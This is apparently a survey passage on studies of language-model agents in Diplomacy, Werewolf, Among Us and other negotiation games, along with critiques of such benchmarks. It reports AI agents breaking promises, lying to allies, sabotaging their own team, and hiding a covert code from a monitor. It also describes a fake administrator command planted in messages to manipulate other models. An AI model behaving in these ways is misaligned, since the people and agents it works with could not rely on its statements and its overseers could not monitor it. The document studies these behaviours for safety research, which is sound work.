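Lorè and colleagues replayed the whole game rather than measuring only the next action, so every changed action could affect what both players did later. Removing the direction at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen's confidence in each choice remained high, so confusion alone did not explain the increase. Removing the direction at layer 20 raised Falcon's switching by 58 points. Removal at layers up to 18 had no significant effect in either model.

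The test shows that the course of the game depends on this part of the activations, which a probe could not have shown. But the researchers did not repeat the removal with random directions, so removing another component of the same size might also have disrupted play. The two kinds of message also favoured different actions, so the direction may represent a preferred move rather than an intention towards the partner. Since the intervention applied to every choice of action, it can't separate each agent's contribution. Removing the direction from only one player would show how much a change inside one network alters the behaviour of the other.

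## Language-model agents in games of negotiation and deception

Most of the agents described so far learned a single game from scratch, whereas a language model is trained on a huge amount of text before it plays the game. Researchers usually turn it into a player by putting the rules, the current situation and the legal moves into a prompt. The policy is then the model together with its prompt, so changing a sentence in the prompt can change how the agent plays without any further training.

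Language models can talk to other players, which lets them make promises, bluff and lie. Many write out private reasoning before they speak or move, so researchers can compare the plan stated there with the agent's public message and its action. The stated plan is useful evidence, but the same network generates it, and it may not describe the computation that produced the move.

### Cicero and *Diplomacy*

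In *Diplomacy*, the first of seven powers to capture 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Each turn, the players exchange messages and then submit their orders. Players need allies because one player's army can support another's attack, but the rules don't require them to keep agreements.

Meta introduced two agents for Diplomacy in 2022. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Diplodocus played a version without messages, while Cicero played the full game, with messages in English. In Cicero, a planning program chose moves and a language model wrote messages to fit them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

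Meta had tried to make Cicero honest. *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of its games and found that Cicero had made a promise it never intended to keep, attacked allies once they were no longer useful, and misled a player into thinking it had a girlfriend. These examples show that Cicero could deceive people, but they don't establish how often it did.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. Before each negotiation, the people entered the moves they planned. They also marked their own lies and any incoming messages they thought were lies. A program extracted promised moves from the messages and counted a promise as broken if the move was missing from the final orders. It counted persuasion as successful if a player adopted a suggested move that was not in the original plan.

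| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Messages with a broken commitment** | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| **Messages the recipient thought were lies** | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |
| **Persuasion attempts that succeeded** | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

People suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from each other, although it broke fewer commitments than they did. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. They knew in advance that they were playing against a program.

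The broken-commitment rates are rough. Only about half of the commitments the program flagged as broken really were, and it missed vaguer betrayals, such as agreeing to an alliance and then ignoring it. Cicero's rate is based on only 53 flagged messages, so the data don't firmly establish that Cicero was more honest than people.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but mostly through its moves rather than its messages. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Winning at *Diplomacy* is therefore poor evidence of skill at negotiating. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

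### *Diplomacy* with ordinary language models

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote a text description of the board that lets general-purpose models play without the game-specific training that Cicero and the Qwen3 model in the previous section received. They tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another checked them against the playing model's next orders.

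On average, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, because that is a share of all messages, and most messages contained no promise.

Some of the broken promises may also have been mistakes. The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models avoided the promises that would most limit their freedom. But support promises are easier to break by accident, because a support order has to name the right units and move, whereas a player can stay neutral by doing nothing. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders in their benchmark as invalid, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

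The researchers also tested how easily one model could manipulate others. Turkey started a turn with every other power as its enemy and had one round of messages to change their minds. Lying worked in 11% of attempts, while inserting a fake administrator command into a message worked in 31%. The targets were all copies of Mistral Small, so stronger models might resist better.

### Deception that the rules allow

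A lie in a game can be obedient, optional or forbidden, and each kind is evidence of something different:

| Status of the lie | Example | What it suggests about the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The role requires it** | A hidden killer in *Among Us* denies the crime | It can play an assigned part |
| **The rules permit it** | A *Diplomacy* player misleads an ally | It will deceive when that seems useful |
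| **It breaks the agent's own promise** | An agent announces one action and takes another | Others can't rely on its announcements in that game |
| **It breaks an instruction** | An agent hides prohibited messages from a monitor | It may disregard limits that people set |

A single lie can fall into more than one of these categories. Cicero's lies, for example, followed the rules of *Diplomacy* but went against what Cicero's designers wanted. The last category is the most direct evidence of a safety problem, but most of the game studies don't test it. Vaid's coding experiments did, because their instructions explicitly prohibited the cheating.

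### Hidden roles in *Among Us* and *Werewolf*

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us* in which Llama 3.2 controlled all the players. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out all the impostors. The impostors secretly kill crewmates and win when the two sides are equal in number. After someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it for three rounds and then vote.

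Another model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, or vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being false. An example is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." It labelled only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Equivocation was more common in games where more players were voted out, but no type of deception reliably predicted who won.

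The high share of equivocation may partly reflect ordinary vagueness, because Gemini labeled statements by innocent crewmates as equivocation too, not just those by impostors. Games with more votes also tend to have more discussion, which gives players more chances to be vague. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a 50-statement sample. However, the study used only one, now old, family of models as players, and newer models might lie more boldly or more successfully.

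*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) studied deception by a player whose own team has reason to trust it. In its version of *Werewolf*, six villagers try to vote out two werewolves, who kill a player each night. One villager, the Seer, can check a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect someone. The researchers gave one player a different objective, either to survive regardless of the team's result or to make its own team lose. They tested Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini, with 30 games per setting.

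With normal objectives, the villagers won about 71% of games. One villager whose only goal was to survive lowered this by almost 14 percentage points on average, though the drop was statistically significant in only a few settings. With that goal, Qwen's Doctor protected itself 38% of the time instead of 5.7%. A saboteur lowered the villagers' win rate more, especially as the Seer, by up to 57 points.

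The agents' private reasoning fell into distinct clusters according to their objectives, while their public statements looked much the same. This suggests that a monitor reading only the conversation could miss a saboteur. But the reasoning may have been easy to sort only because the agents repeated the objectives given in their prompts. The saboteur was also following the experimenters' instructions, so the study measures how much damage a compromised agent can do, not how often models turn against their teams.

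### Announcing one thing and doing another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, built their experiments around promises that the agents chose for themselves. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game, and each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately stated the action it planned to take.
2. The agents took turns announcing an action to the group.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and chose its real action.

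Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other. An agent broke its commitment if its action $a^{\text{act}}$ differed from its announcement $a^{\text{pub}}$. The break counted as premeditated if the announcement also differed from the private plan $a^{\text{plan}}$:

$$\text{premeditation rate} = \frac{\text{cases where } a^{\text{act}} \ne a^{\text{pub}} \text{ and } a^{\text{pub}} \ne a^{\text{plan}}}{\text{cases where } a^{\text{act}} \ne a^{\text{pub}}}$$

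If an agent breaks 50 announcements, and in 45 of those cases it had planned a different action from the one it announced, its rate is 90%.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, covering about 126,000 decisions. How often each model broke its announcements depended on the game. When playing with copies of itself, Claude kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on the group's lowest effort, but broke 61.9% in one where somebody has to volunteer to accept a lower reward. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across two of the games, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%.

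GPT-5.2's 96.7% came from the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each earns 3 points. Switching to the expensive meal raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 points and lowers each other diner's payoff by 1.2. If everyone switches, each earns $3 + 3.8 - 4 \times 1.2 = 2$ points.

Groups of GPT-5.2 agents almost always ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 each. Groups of Llama agents broke even more of their announcements (98.4%), but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which earned them about 3. A high rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone was harmed.

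In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had planned over 90% of the breaks in advance. The prompts probably contributed, because agents were told to maximise their outcome, asked separately what they would do and what they would say, and reminded of their private plan before the final choice. An agent could easily read this as an invitation to bluff. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

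Mixing models caused clearer harm. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points in the Diner's Dilemma, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. Llama tended to order cheaply when others said they would, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, although Llama could see that the others had lied.

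When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But they still weren't cooperating, and their payoffs stayed at 2. A test that measured only honesty would count this as a complete success.

Other studies compare words with actions. A companion paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), looks at promises in one-round games. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what 20 GPT-5 mini agents declare in a sustainability game with what they do next. In *Age of LLM* (2026), whose 15 models include GPT-5.5, pairs of models fight a war and can send each other free messages. In the endgame, 28% of the losing side's messages made threats it could not carry out. Models announced that they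 were building a missile silo only 14% of the time, compared with 41% for tanks. This could be concealment or an unintended omission.

### *Cooperate to Compete*

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, designed a game in which negotiation matters more than it did for Cicero. Four players fight over 12 territories on a simplified *Risk* board. Each has a secret objective of conquering two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, but no deal is binding. Players can also send troops to support an opponent.

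The researchers ran over 1,100 games. In 82 of them, one person played against three models. They replayed the same starting positions with models only, using a random mix of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro separately because it was one of the strongest models.

| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
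|---|---|---|---|
| **Games won** | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| **Negotiations that ended in a deal** | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| **Deals accepted without a counteroffer** | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| **Promises of troops per deal** | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| **Agreements kept** | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| **Negotiations with a deceptive message** | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People bargained harder and rarely promised troops. (The paper gives their rate of closing deals as 83.5% in its results but 73.5% in its introduction.) They were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their difference from the mixed models could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.43$). O'Neill and colleagues nevertheless describe people as significantly less reliable than the models.

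Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the mixed models did, but also deceived its partners in more negotiations. A player can do both by keeping its promises while hiding, for example, that it needs its partner's territory to win. A test that only counts broken promises would miss this kind of deception. The deception rates come from the models' private reasoning, so there are no equivalent rates for human players.

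The researchers then changed the prompt of one player at a time and ran each version from 162 starting positions:

| Change | Games won |
|---|---|
| **None** | 22.2% |
| **No negotiation** | 12.3% |
| **Negotiate with only one opponent** | 16.7% |
| **Bargain more aggressively** | 30.9% |
| **Seek more support** | 30.9% |
| **Deceive when necessary** | 32.7% |

When the agent was told to deceive, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, and the share of agreements kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%. Its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, a gain of 17 wins. But it won only three more games than when it was told to bargain harder, so the results don't show that dishonesty was the better strategy.

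The gain also depends on the opponents. Only one player can win each game, so if all four had the deceptive prompt, their average win rate could not exceed 25%. The prompt worked against models that accepted most offers, but it might have hurt a player whose opponents had learned to distrust such offers.

### *GT-HarmBench*

While *Cooperate to Compete* studies one complicated game closely, *GT-HarmBench* uses 1,535 short scenarios, each with two players and one decision. GPT-5.1 matched risks from an existing catalogue of AI risks to six simple games and wrote a scenario for each match. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. GPT-5.1 also filtered the scenarios. Two people classified a sample of 30 by game type and agreed with each other on 26.

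Each of 15 models played against itself. The main score, how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff, was 61% overall. Both sides cooperated in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 77% of games of chicken. Scores varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%. More capable models did not consistently score higher. Pairing different models lowered the average by 6 points, and most of that drop fell on the most cooperative models.

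The way the games were presented also changed the results. Adding explicit numbers to the stories lowered the score in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 10.6 points on average. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In games where players only need to pick the same option, shuffling the options lowered the score by 10.5 points, so part of the models' apparent coordination came from choosing whichever option was listed first.

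The experiments also included text describing institutions. One of these, a trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each player, raised the score by 31 points. But a communication channel that helps in one type of game can be dangerous in another. In chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26% after non-binding messages and to 38% after contracts, because a model that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight.

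### Searching for behaviours with Fig

Benchmarks such as *GT-HarmBench* fix the scenarios in advance. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, start with a behaviour and look for games that bring it out. Given a description such as "covert coordination", their tool works roughly as follows:

1. It splits the behaviour into more specific ones and writes criteria for recognising them.
2. It searches a catalogue of 135 text games for suitable ones and invents new games.
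3. It proposes changes to the rules, the opponents, or what the tested model knows.
4. A coding agent builds the modified games, along with automatic checks for the behaviour.
5. The tested models play, and a language model judges the records alongside the automatic checks.

In one signalling game, a sender must help a receiver guess a hidden state, but its instructions forbid revealing the state and a monitor penalises it for doing so. It can send only "Received." or "Received!", and the receiver treats the exclamation mark as a code. Using the code helps the sender win but breaks an explicit rule. Fig checks that each game sets out such rules clearly at the start, so that breaking one can't be mistaken for ordinary good play.

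Gu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max Prime, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.7 on 204 scenarios. Each model played every scenario three times, with instructions to play to win.

| Behaviour | Scenarios | Games with an attempt | Scenarios with at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 50 | 79.6% | 86.0% |
| **Deception** | 31 | 54.8% | 80.6% |
| **Betrayal** | 38 | 49.7% | 81.6% |
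| **Sabotage** | 33 | 43.1% | 72.7% |
| **Exploiting loopholes** | 28 | 30.3% | 71.4% |
| **Covert coordination** | 24 | 13.3% | 33.3% |

These rates are weak evidence of how often models behave this way in general, because Fig deliberately builds situations where the behaviour is advantageous. Where unmodified games were available as controls, Fig's changes raised the rate of attempts by an average of 10.9%, so the original games already produced much of the same behaviour.

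Claude refused to take part, so the study excluded it. The averages therefore cover only the models that played. This makes them harder to interpret, since refusing to sabotage another player may be the desired result in a safety test.

### The case against another prisoner's dilemma

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that games like these can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. It gives four reasons. The games are too simple, but more complicated ones would make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models are sensitive to wording, and the classic games are probably in their training data. Models are also not yet very strategic, so an agent may cooperate only because it failed to work out that betrayal would benefit it. Finally, they may behave differently when they recognise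 a test.

Strong evidence supports the concern about wording. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square" in the same game, all four models switched to an unstable mixture of the two. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to routinely vary such details, including how they describe an agent's personality and record its memory. The prompt in *Cooperate to Compete* also uses a questionable label, "Collude", for the action that starts a private conversation.

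*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that models do more than recall what they have read. Its evidence is that many of the situations were new, that each model had its own style, and that the models' written explanations showed them adapting to opponents. The first point is the strongest, because different styles could also come from different training data, and a plausible explanation may not be the real cause of a move.

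A better test is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes such a test. One version of each game has a new story and new labels but the same payoffs. Another version of the repeated dilemma makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does, so a model that still defects is following a script. The researchers also ask each model separately whether it can name the game, to check whether models that recognise a game are more likely to follow the script.

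Researchers know less about whether models recognise a test. In *GT-HarmBench*, a judge read reasoning from ten models and found signs in only 0.34% of cases that a model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the prompt told the models that they were playing a variant of *Risk*, so it is uncertain whether a model that lies in a board game would also lie to a business partner.

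The argument that models aren't strategic enough has weakened. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did in *Cooperate to Compete*, although the 40 people came from one university and had no special training in the game.

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring properties of agents, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so is against its interests, how well it judges others' trustworthiness, and how easy it is to exploit. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcomes of interactions, and separately test how strongly a given agent shows it. Because each test targets one property, researchers could use many tasks to check that a result doesn't depend on the wording of a single game.

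However, properties can also depend on the situation. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its announcements in one of Shi and colleagues' games and broke most in another, a difference that a single trustworthiness score would have hidden. The Foundation accepts that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, but still considers simulations useful for testing predictions. For example, researchers could measure how often several models keep promises that put them at a disadvantage in unfamiliar tasks, then predict how often each will break its deals in *Cooperate to Compete* before running the games. If the predictions failed, the researchers would know that their measure had left out something important.
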